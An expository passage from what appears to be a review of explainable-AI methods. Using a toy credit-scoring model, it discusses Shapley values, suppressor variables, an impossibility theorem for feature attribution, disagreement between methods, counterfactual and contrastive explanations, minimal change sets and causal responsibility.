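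A third approach uses knowledge of how the features affect one another. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) credits a feature with its total effect on the prediction, including the part that passes through other features, and reports the direct and indirect parts separately. In the example above, the split depends on why the two inputs are equal. If *x*₂ causes *x*₁, setting *x*₂ to 1 also makes *x*₁ equal to 1, so each input gets 0.25, and all of *x*₂'s share is indirect. If *x*₁ causes *x*₂, or if something else causes both, *x*₁ gets the whole 0.5.

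This is attractive for giving advice, because paying off a debt may well change several entries at once. But someone has to supply the causal relations among the features, which can rarely be determined from data alone. Lee and colleagues extend the idea with "counterfactual Shapley values", which are based on what would have happened to this particular individual under different conditions. These values give more credit to unusual causes, so lightning explains a forest fire better than oxygen does. Lee and colleagues prove that a variable gets no credit if it could not have affected the outcome. But their method requires even stronger causal knowledge, and in one of their image experiments they could only calculate bounds for the values.

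### Suppressor variables

The earlier example of patients weighed in their clothes has a simple algebraic form. Let *z* be the quantity to predict, and let *x*₁ = *z* + *η* and *x*₂ = *η*, where *η* is random noise. The best predictor is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which equals *z* exactly, but a model that had only *x*₂ could do no better than guess.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for the output of many explanation methods on a slightly more general version of this problem. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, and SHAP with either method of removal all assign importance to *x*₂. Counterfactual explanations also include *x*₂, because the nearest input with a different decision differs in both features. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't help either. If the two features' noise has a correlation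 of 0.8 and is three times as large in *x*₁ as in *x*₂, the weight of *x*₂ in the best model is 2.4 times as large as that of *x*₁.

A few methods do assign *x*₂ zero importance, because they use the statistics of the data as well as the model. One of them replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. That covariance is zero for *x*₂ because the output here is just *z*, which is unrelated to the noise. But Wilming and colleagues studied only a linear problem with two features, and the right answer is less clear when features interact.

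Entering a different number for *x*₂ changes the output, because *x*₂ is in the formula. This is the obvious defence of the other methods, but Haufe and colleagues question it in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A heavier coat adds the same amount to the scale reading and to the recorded weight of the clothes, so the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone alters one of the two numbers by itself. Whether the model "uses" the coat therefore depends on whether one changes the coat itself or only the number entered for the clothes. Causal Shapley values do not remove this difficulty. If the noise averages zero, they give *x*₂ a value of −*x*₂/2, because in half the orders the method has already fixed *x*₁ when it switches *x*₂.

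A ranking of features can mislead an auditor. Suppose blood pressure predicts a disease and age does not, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will subtract the part of blood pressure that is due to age. Age then gets a substantial attribution, and an auditor might conclude that the model treats old age as a sign of the disease, when it is correcting blood pressure for age.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, looked for a similar problem in image networks. They added a faint watermark to photographs of cats and dogs and trained networks in three settings. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, which made it a useful clue. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none did. The networks trained in the first setting relied on the watermark. On photographs where it was no longer informative, their chance of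 scoring a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat fell from 92% to 79%.

Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three settings, including for networks that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. Some of this importance may be justified, since an unfamiliar watermark can change a network's score. Still, a developer couldn't tell from one of these maps whether the network had learned to rely on the watermark. This makes successes such as the discovery of snow in the wolf pictures less convincing unless another test confirms them.

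### Necessity and sufficiency

People who read a short list of reasons often assume that the outcome depended on them, or that they were enough to produce it. Both assumptions are false for the credit model's two-item list, *D* and *I*. Correcting either one alone does not reverse the refusal, and an applicant with only those two marks would score −0.5 and get the loan.

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) measured how often the features ranked by LIME and SHAP were necessary or sufficient for a prediction. They took 200 test cases from each of three real datasets, one on income and two on credit, and used two programs to search for changes to the input that would reverse the prediction. The programs could change only the feature in question when testing whether it was necessary, and everything except that feature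 when testing whether it was sufficient. If they could reverse the prediction with the feature held fixed as often as they could without that restriction, the feature was not sufficient.

In the German credit data, which has 20 features, changing one of the top three features reversed the prediction in fewer than half of the attempts, and often in fewer than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three reversed it almost every time. Sufficiency was close to zero for every top feature in the income data and the German data. In the third dataset, from LendingClub, the dominant feature was a loan grade that the company assigns to summarise risk. LIME ranked it first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one reversal, but the sufficiency measure stayed below 20% when the search was for a varied set of reversals.

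These numbers make LIME and SHAP look slightly worse than they are. We would expect 17 features together to do more than one, and almost no single feature could guarantee a decision whatever the other 19 were. Higher-ranked features were also generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones. But changing all of the top three together still failed to reverse the decision for some applicants, and the ranking was sometimes in the wrong order. On a model of hospital admissions with 222 features, changing LIME's third feature produced almost twice as many reversals as changing its first or second. Mothilal and colleagues recommend using both kinds of explanation, which seems right as long as the reader knows which question each one answers.

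Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have constructed more extreme cases, in which irrelevant features get large Shapley values. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any feature is dropped. In a small example of how this can happen, a model assigns risk grades from two yes/no features. If *x*₁ is 1, the grade is 1 whatever *x*₂ is. If *x*₁ is 0, the grade is 0 when *x*₂ is 1 and 4 when *x*₂ is 0.

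For someone with both features equal to 1, *x*₁ alone fixes the grade and *x*₂ is irrelevant. This person's grade is 1 and the average over the four possible inputs is 1.5, so the two features divide a difference of −0.5. Learning *x*₁ first changes the average from 1.5 to 1, and learning it after *x*₂ changes the average from 0.5 to 1. These changes cancel, so *x*₁ gets 0 and *x*₂ gets the whole −0.5.

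The best reply is that *x*₂ affects other people's grades, and the attribution compares this person with all of them. If the reference input is a single person with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, *x*₁ gets all the credit. This reply justifies the Shapley value as a comparison with a chosen reference, but not as a measure of what determined this person's grade.

### An impossibility theorem

Attributions may reveal little about the effect of a change, as the two lenders described earlier show. Both models give the refused applicant the same four attributions. If the applicant corrects *H*, the first lender's score falls to −0.5 and the lender approves the loan, but the second lender's score falls only to 1.5 and that lender still refuses. Someone who saw only the attributions could not tell the two lenders apart.

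Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for methods with two properties. The attributions add up to the score difference, and if the model is a sum of functions of single features, the method treats each function separately. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The proof is easiest to follow with one feature. Suppose the feature's reference value is 0 and its actual value is 1, and the score is also 0 at the first and 1 at the second. The attribution has to be 1. But the score could be rising at the actual value, or it could have risen above 1 earlier and now be falling. Raising the feature a little would raise the score in the first model and lower it in the second, yet the attribution is 1 in both. Changing the score at the reference can also set the feature's attribution to any number,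 even if the model stays the same near the actual value.

A user might have a rule for guessing from the attributions whether the score rises or falls. The rule has a lowest chance of being right across all rising models, and another across all falling models. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1, a total that a coin flip already achieves. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours near the input, such as responding to a feature and ignoring it.

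The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary within some range around its actual value, and at least part of the reference must lie outside that range. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and have a simple piecewise linear form elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size easily satisfy the second assumption. The theorem does not cover the credit model, because that model's features have only two values, but the two lenders show the same ambiguity.

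Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. That is too broad, because the theorem concerns what a user can infer from certain methods in the worst case. Several things escape it:

- If the user knows that the model is linear, the attributions reveal its behaviour.
- The plain gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change.
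- Running the model on many nearby inputs answers the question directly, although this can be expensive. In one example with ten features, detecting whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1% takes about 20,000 runs for a success rate above 90%. This assumes a limit on how fast the output can change.

A worst-case theorem may not describe typical trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

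SHAP was designed to divide the difference between a prediction and a reference value among the features, and the theorem does not show that it does this wrongly. But people also use SHAP to predict the effects of changing features. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. That inference is not valid in general, and checking it requires changing the criteria and recalculating the benefit.

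### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly ignored differences in the exact numbers and worried when the methods gave different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

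The researchers then compared six methods on tabular data, news articles and photographs. The amount of disagreement varied enormously:

- For a network that predicted reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants.
- For news articles, most pairs put the same word in the same position for less than 10% of the top 11 words.
- For photographs divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001.

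Methods that measure different things can be expected to disagree somewhat. If the marks in the credit model can take values between 0 and 1, the gradient at the refused application is 4 for *H* and *U*, 3 for *D* and 2.5 for *I*. Integrated gradients gives 2 for *H* and *U*, 3 for *D* and 2.5 for *I*. The rank correlation between these lists is −0.78, although both calculations are exact. The gradient measures the effect of a small change to the present application, while integrated gradients divides the whole difference in the model's output between that application and a clean record among the marks.

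Few users seem to reason this way. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They also asked how participants settle such conflicts at work. In 86% of the answers, participants either gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know.

More recent papers find other sources of disagreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, examines how the settings of a single method can change its attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions and traces differences in their attributions to the type of model. A lender that replaced one type of model with another might therefore make the same decisions but give applicants different reasons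 for them.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) partly accepts the view that disagreement between explanation methods is informative because they measure different things. But it argues that a claim about an explanation's stability then means little unless it names the method, just as a claim of statistical significance means little unless it names the test. It adds that doctors still need guidance they can act on, which several conflicting rankings do not provide.

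One proposed remedy is to train models so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control the amount of disagreement during training. This may be useful if it produces simpler models that are easier to explain, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation supports the conclusion someone wants to draw. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all assign importance to the noise in the suppressor example, so a doctor who compared them could still mistake the weight of a patient's clothes for a symptom.

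## Finding what change would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, so a refused applicant doesn't have to work out from attributions which entries to correct. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused them at an income of £30,000 but would have lent to them at £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives this example and argues that people should get such explanations after every automated decision, good or bad. The explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time, without anyone having to describe how the model works internally. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2014 method for documents, which found the words whose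 removal would stop a model from labelling a website as adult content.

### Searching for the nearest approval

Training a neural network means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights until the outputs are close to the right ones. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. They look for the input *x*′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

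Here *x* is the actual input, *f* is the model, *y*′ is the score the person wants, and *d* measures the distance between inputs. The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises differing from the actual input. The number λ sets the balance between them. The search starts with a small λ and raises it until the score is close enough to the target.

For the refused applicant in the credit model, let the target score be −0.5 and the distance be the number of changed marks. Leaving the application alone gives a loss of 16λ (λ × 4²), because its score of 3.5 is 4 points from the target. Removing the short credit history (*H*) reaches the target exactly and gives a loss of 1, whatever λ is. Changing nothing therefore has the lowest loss until λ reaches 1/16, after which changing *H* and changing the high card use (*U*) tie for the lowest.

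With four yes/no marks, one can try every combination. For a neural network, Wachter and colleagues search with the same optimisation software that trains it. The search can get stuck at an answer that is best only among similar ones, so they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The others can serve as alternative answers.

The choice of distance matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. One white student with an above-average prediction had a GPA of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48. Three distances gave three answers:

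| Distance | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Sum of squared changes, each divided by the feature's standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Sum of absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The first answer is impossible because nobody has a negative GPA. GPA covers a much narrower range than LSAT scores, so a plain sum of squares treats a large change in GPA as a small one. Wachter and colleagues recommend the last distance. The median absolute deviation is the typical gap between a feature's values and their median, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. Adding absolute changes instead of squares also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the answer easier to read.

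This recommendation doesn't settle the credit case, however. The median absolute deviation of a yes/no feature is zero unless exactly half the people have it, and dividing by zero is impossible, so someone has to decide by hand how far apart a clean record and a delinquency are.

### Ruling out useless answers

The nearest input that reverses the decision may be one that no person could have. In the law school data, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the first searches returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the result closer to the original input. In a second experiment, on diabetes risk, they also kept every feature within the range found in the training data.

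Images are harder to explain this way because the same mathematics produces adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but given a completely different label. Such a picture is very close to the original but lies slightly outside the space of real photographs. Wachter and colleagues therefore think researchers need a better description of that space before they can rely on counterfactual explanations of images.

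Later methods add requirements. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) lists the usual ones: the change should be small, involve few features, and be something a person can do; the result should resemble cases in the training data; and the computer should find the change quickly. These requirements can conflict. For example, the change that involves the fewest features may be a large jump in income, while several modest changes might be easier to make.

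Since no single answer is best for everyone, Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different ones. Software for this has become common. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) compares explanation tools for tabular data, eleven of which produce altered inputs that change the output. Nine of the eleven let the user restrict what may change, and five can search for a varied set of answers. The paper's own tool also accepts incomplete questions and returns ranges. In a toy example, a room is at −10°C and a heater adds an unknown amount of warmth. The tool calculates that a cup of water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. A range like that could be more useful to an applicant than a single figure that is just enough to change the decision. However, the tool works on decision trees, so for any other model it needs a tree that closely imitates the model.

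### Every way to reverse the refusal

For the credit model one can go further and list every way out, including changes to the delinquency (*D*) and the recent inquiries (*I*).

| Marks removed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | Refuse |
| *H* | −0.5 | Approve |
| *U* | −0.5 | Approve |
| *D* | 0.5 | Refuse |
| *I* | 1 | Refuse |
| *D* and *I* | −2 | Approve |

A minimal change set is a set of features whose change reverses the decision only if all of them are changed. The refused applicant has three: {*H*}, {*U*} and {*D*, *I*}. Removing *H* and *D* together would also bring approval, but that set isn't minimal because removing *H* alone is enough. The pair {*D*, *I*} is minimal even though the other two sets are smaller, because removing *D* or *I* alone wouldn't reverse the decision.

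A sufficient set of marks guarantees the refusal whatever allowed values the other features take. *H*, *U* and *D* together give a score of at least 1, and *H*, *U* and *I* give at least 0.5, so both sets are sufficient. *H* and *U* alone are not, because an applicant with only those two marks scores −2. If either *H* or *U* is missing, the score cannot exceed −0.5. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {*H*, *U*, *D*} and {*H*, *U*, *I*}.

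These two families contain the same information. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that each minimal sufficient set includes at least one feature from every minimal change set, with no feature that could be removed without missing one of those sets, and vice versa. A minimal sufficient set built from the change sets {*H*}, {*U*} and {*D*, *I*} must therefore contain *H*, *U* and either *D* or *I*, which gives exactly the two sets above.

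If someone fixes a group of features that shares none with some change set, they can still change everything in that set and reverse the decision, so the group is not sufficient. If the group shares at least one feature with every change set, no change to the remaining features can reverse the decision, so the group is sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues took the theorem from the diagnosis of faulty devices. In the 1980s, Raymond Reiter had worked out the same relation between sets of components that cannot all be working and sets whose failure would account for the fault. The relation holds when the question is why the output was not anything else, but it does not apply as it stands when there are several possible outputs and the question is about one particular foil.

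A feature can therefore reverse the decision by itself exactly when it belongs to every sufficient set. *H* and *U* are in both sufficient sets, so either can reverse the decision alone, while *D* and *I* are in only one each.

Ignatiev and colleagues used one-feature change sets to find a fault in a model they had trained to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a picture of a real 6, SHAP highlighted pixels in the middle and at the edges without making it clear why they mattered. Many of the edge pixels were change sets on their own, meaning that changing any one of them made the model classify the picture as fake. The image generator sometimes left grey pixels at the edge, and the model had learned to use them as a sign of a fake. Many pixels in the middle mattered only in pairs. Change sets are more informative than brightness on a heatmap because they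 distinguish pixels that can reverse the prediction alone from those that can do so only together with another pixel.

Which sets are sufficient also depends on which combinations of features are allowed. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) studies cases where some combinations cannot occur. Suppose everyone with high card use also has recent inquiries. Then any applicant with *H* and *U* also has *I*, so the score is at least 0.5 and {*H*, *U*} is sufficient without a third member. Changing the pair {*D*, *I*} is also no longer a possible way to reverse the decision, because the applicant cannot lose the inquiries while keeping the high card use.

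Explanations of images often use a weaker test, which checks only that a few pixels produce the label when everything else is masked. Pixels that are sufficient against a blank background may not be sufficient against others. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* gives an example in which a network classifies a small set of pixels from a photograph as "ladybug", but changes the label to "newt" when a few more pixels of the same photograph are revealed.

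Checking every background takes a lot of computation. Ignatiev and colleagues used software that solves logical constraints to do it for models that combine 50 small decision trees per class. Finding all the sets took about 17 seconds per applicant on the German credit data and a tenth of a second on the Lending data. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods are still hard to apply to state-of-the-art networks.

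### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

The causal tradition arrives at the same sets in a different way. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) revises the three-part definition that Halpern and Judea Pearl had proposed for the causes of a particular event. It changes the second condition, which requires that other values of the supposed cause would have prevented the outcome. When testing this condition, one may now hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had.

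Suppose the causal model contains only the application's entries and the decision, and changing one entry doesn't change another. Holding the other entries at their actual values then makes no difference, because they would have stayed there anyway. The second condition becomes "changing these features alone reverses the decision", and the third rules out sets that include unnecessary features. So the actual causes of the refusal are exactly the minimal change sets: *H*, *U*, and the combination of *D* and *I*.

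The original definition was more permissive because it allowed other variables to be given values they did not actually have. If the applicant had no recent inquiries, the refusal would depend on the delinquency, since the score would be 1 with *D* and −2 without it. *D* is therefore a cause by itself under the original definition, but only part of a cause under the 2015 version. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) notes that Halpern prefers the later version and suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause may be part of a cause in this technical sense.

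The difference is clearest when more causes are present than the outcome needs. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. Removing only one of them changes nothing, as with the rain and the sprinkler. Under the 2015 definition, the cause is the lightning and the match together. If the fire had needed both, each would count as a separate cause.

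A third lender could behave in the same way if it started from −6 and added a penalty of 7 for a delinquency, recent inquiries or both. An applicant with all four marks would score 1. Correcting only *D* or only *I* would leave the score at 1, but correcting both would lower it to −6. An explanation based only on single changes would leave this applicant thinking that nothing in the record mattered.

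Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a measure of degree. A factor's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6.

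In the credit model, changing *H* or *U* alone reverses the decision, so each has a responsibility of 1. *D* matters only once *I* has been removed, and *I* only once *D* has been removed, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. The Shapley values instead rank *D* and *I* above *H* and *U*. Responsibility also distinguishes the original lender from the additive one introduced earlier, which the Shapley values could not do.

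| Lender's score | Minimal change sets | Minimal sufficient sets | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 + 4*HU* + 3*D* + 2.5*I* | {*H*}, {*U*}, {*D*, *I*} | {*H*, *U*, *D*}, {*H*, *U*, *I*} | *H* and *U* 1; *D* and *I* 1/2 |
| −6 + 2*H* + 2*U* + 3*D* + 2.5*I* | Any two marks | Any three marks | 1/2 each |
| −6, plus 7 if *D* or *I* | {*D*, *I*} | {*D*}, {*I*} | *D* and *I* 1/2; *H* and *U* 0 |

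People seem to assign responsibility in roughly this way. Miller reports that they tend to regard more responsible events as better explanations. He also cites experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility within a group better than a simple counterfactual test did. These findings are evidence that the measure is plausible to people, but it is faithful to the model because it is calculated from the model's actual outputs.

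But responsibility is a coarse measure. It counts how many features have to change and ignores how much each one moves the score, so the additive lender's 3-point delinquency and 2-point card use get equal responsibility. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) notes that responsibility is also intractable to compute in general, even when every feature is yes/no, though the calculation needs only the model's outputs.

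An analysis of inputs and outputs can also miss the order in which a system does things. Halpern discusses a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's would have broken the bottle anyway, but most people call only Suzy's throw the cause. Suppose a lender's program checks for a delinquency first, refuses at once if it finds one, and otherwise checks for inquiries. It makes the same decisions as the lender with the 7-point penalty, but it never runs the second check for an applicant with both marks. If the causal model includes the two checks as variables, we can hold the second at "did not fire" and remove the delinquency, and the refusal disappears. That makes *D* the cause, not *I*. An explanation of what the program did should therefore include that it stopped at the first check, though someone choosing what to correct still needs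 to know about both marks.

### Which answer to give

The refused applicant can reverse the decision in three ways, but real models can allow many more. In Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments, the average number of minimal change sets per case ranged from about 2 on the Lending data to about 67 on the German credit data. Sixty-seven alternatives are too many to expect an applicant to read, so a lender that has found them all still has to choose which ones to present.

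The individual sets are at least short, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 features across the six datasets, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for the sufficient sets. A lender could give the shortest few, or those that involve different parts of the applicant's life. Many sets can be valid answers because each would have reversed the decision, so a lender would be wrong to present one of them as *the* reason.

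Deciding what may change is a more serious problem, because it can alter which features count as causes. Bertossi points out that the analyst must declare which variables are open to intervention, and that this choice depends on the application. Suppose the lender treats past inquiries as fixed because nobody can undo them. Changing the pair {*D*, *I*} is then no longer an option. Changing *D* alone does not reverse the decision, and the only other useful changes, to *H* or *U*, reverse it without *D*. The delinquency's responsibility therefore drops from 1/2 to 0, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

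Choosing the distance measure requires similar judgements. Treating a year's wait as easy and a cut in spending as hard assumes a view of what a lender may reasonably ask of people, and difficulty ratings that suit a salaried applicant may be wrong for one who cares for a sick parent. Statistics of the training data cannot supply these ratings, because they measure how much a feature varies between people, not how hard it is for one person to change it. It is probably best to separate explanation from advice. An explanation of the refusal should allow every feature to change, including age and race. Restrictions on which features may change belong in the advice, where the applicant can dispute them.

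This separation matters for detecting discrimination. Wachter and colleagues show results for five students, two of them Black. For both Black students, the search proposed changing race to white as well as raising the LSAT score. With this kind of distance, such a result shows that the prediction depended on race. A lender that sensibly barred changes to race, because nobody can act on them, would have hidden this dependence. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual explanation that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways the decision depended on the input.

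A lender could exploit this freedom. If it sets the distance for changing *H* or *U* at 3 and for changing *D* or *I* at 1, the nearest approval requires removing both the delinquency and the inquiries, at a total distance of 2. The lender can then truthfully tell the applicant that they would have got the loan without them. The applicant can't tell from this explanation that lower card use would also have been enough. To find the omission, an outsider has to know the distance and the restrictions, or be able to run the model with different ones. Even an honest lender may give different answers on different days if it searches a neural network from random starting points.

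### From explanation to advice

Changing one entry on a form is a different intervention from changing the applicant's circumstances, which may change other entries too. Consider an applicant with a short history, high card use and a delinquency but no recent inquiries. Their score is 1, and without the delinquency it would be −2. Suppose the bureau will clear the delinquency once the applicant settles the debt, but the applicant can get the money only by applying to other lenders, and those applications count as inquiries. If the applicant follows the explanation and clears the delinquency this way, they end up with *H*, *U* and *I*, a score of 0.5 and a second refusal.

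White and d'Avila Garcez describe a 2021 paper by Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues that makes this objection in general form. When features influence one another, changing one can change others, so the nearest approved input may be out of reach or needlessly burdensome to achieve. Karimi and colleagues study recourse, meaning what a person can do to obtain a different decision, and propose searching for the least burdensome set of actions instead of the nearest set of feature values. They treat each action as an intervention in a causal model of the person's circumstances and work out all its consequences before running the lender's model on the result. Those consequences can also make approval easier to reach, because one action may change several features. Waiting two years, for example, may lengthen a credit history and let old inquiries expire.

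As with causal Shapley values, the causal model is hard to obtain, and Karimi and colleagues admit that the true one is rarely known. Images raise the same problem. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) observes that pixels may be causally connected and that no current approach to explanation seems to deal with these connections.

Wachter and colleagues knew that they were treating features as independent, and they defend this for checking a record for mistakes. Someone doing that can reasonably assume that a wrong entry has no effect on the others. If the bureau recorded another person's late payment by accident, deleting it will not create an inquiry. So the simple counterfactual explanation works well for contesting a decision and much less well for planning.

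Even sound recourse may be bad for the lender. Shmueli and colleagues stress that a predictive model reflects correlations, so recourse based on it may include changes that don't affect whether the applicant repays, such as moving a card balance to a relative's account.

### Whether a single counterfactual explains anything

White and d'Avila Garcez accept that a counterfactual explanation names some of the causes of an output but call it shallow. In their example, a bank refused Mr Jones at an income of $32,000 but would have accepted him at $35,000. He can't tell from this whether the model responded to every extra dollar or ignored his income until it reached exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. Following the philosopher James Woodward, they argue that an explanation needs a general relation between cause and effect as well as particular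 cases, just as no physicist would be content with a list of instances and no equation.

The CLEAR method fits an equation to the model's behaviour near the case being explained and reports counterfactuals alongside it. In one example, a network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing marital status to "married" raised this to 0.57, while the fitted equation predicted 0.61. CLEAR reports this error of 0.04, so the reader can see how far to trust the equation. This improves on LIME's linear model alone because CLEAR checks the equation at the point where the decision changes.

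The objection has less force against a complete list of minimal change sets. In the credit model, removing an adverse mark never raises the score, so anyone who knows that {*H*}, {*U*} and {*D*, *I*} are the only minimal change sets can work out the lender's rule for every applicant. The lender refuses people who have a short history, high card use, and at least one of the other two marks. This is the kind of general relation Woodward asks for. The list would reveal less about a model in which the same change can help one applicant and harm another. It also omits the size of the score, so an applicant whose interest rate depends on the score would still need the equation. White and d'Avila Garcez accept that a bank customer may want only the main features, while a data scientist may want the most accurate equation.

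## Explaining why one output was given rather than another

A contrastive explanation compares the actual output with one particular alternative, called the foil, and identifies the features that favoured the actual output. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, it doesn't have to include a change to the input that would produce a different output.

Some authors also use the word "contrastive" for counterfactual explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues, for example, call a minimal change set a contrastive explanation. Miller objects to this usage in *Contrastive Explanation*, a later paper with the same title as Lipton's. He argues that most AI methods for answering "why not?" questions are counterfactual rather than contrastive, because they don't explicitly use the difference between the fact and the foil.

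If a model has only two outputs, there is only one possible foil. The first lender either refuses or approves, so its refusal can only contrast with an approval. Its score already compares default with repayment, so any attribution of that score divides up a difference between them. The choice of foil starts to matter when a model has three or more outputs.

### A lender with three outputs

Suppose another lender can refuse an application, send it to a member of staff for review, or offer a smaller loan. It computes a score for each output and chooses the highest. An applicant with a delinquency and recent inquiries gets these points:

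| Feature | Refuse | Review | Smaller loan | Refuse rather than review | Refuse rather than smaller loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Recent inquiries | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The delinquency adds 5 points to refusal and the inquiries add 2, so an ordinary ranking of the reasons for refusal puts the delinquency first. But the delinquency also adds 5 points to review, so it can't explain why the lender refused the application rather than reviewing it. Subtracting the review points from the refusal points leaves 0 for the delinquency and 2 for the inquiries. If the applicant asks why the lender refused rather than offering the smaller loan, the differences are 5 for the delinquency and 0 for the inquiries.

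An attribution of 0 means only that the delinquency did nothing to separate refusal from review. The delinquency was still important, since it put both of them well ahead of the smaller loan.

A feature can also favour the actual output over the foil even if changing that feature wouldn't produce the foil. Suppose review starts with a score of −1 while the other two outputs start at 0. The inquiries still favour refusal over review by 2 points, but the lender would refuse even without them, by 5 points to 4.

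### Attributing the difference between two scores

Language models choose each word, or piece of a word, from tens of thousands of possibilities, so each choice has tens of thousands of foils. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually give the most weight to the last word, "from", which explains little more than why the next word ends in "-ing". An explanation of why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog", and an explanation of why it chose "barking" rather than "walking" highlights "stop".

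Their method takes an ordinary attribution and replaces the score with a difference between two scores. Let *q*(*t*) and *q*(*f*) be the model's scores for the actual word and the foil, and let *q*₋ᵢ be the same scores after erasing word *i* from the text. The attribution of word *i* is then

[*q*(*t*) − *q*₋ᵢ(*t*)] − [*q*(*f*) − *q*₋ᵢ(*f*)]

The first bracket measures how much the word helps the actual output, and the second how much it helps the foil. For the lender's delinquency this is 5 − 5 = 0. Erasing every word in turn takes many runs of the model, so Yin and Neubig also offer a cheaper approximation that uses gradients:

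∇ᵢ[*q*(*t*) − *q*(*f*)] · *xᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is the list of numbers that represents word *i* inside the model, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to those numbers.

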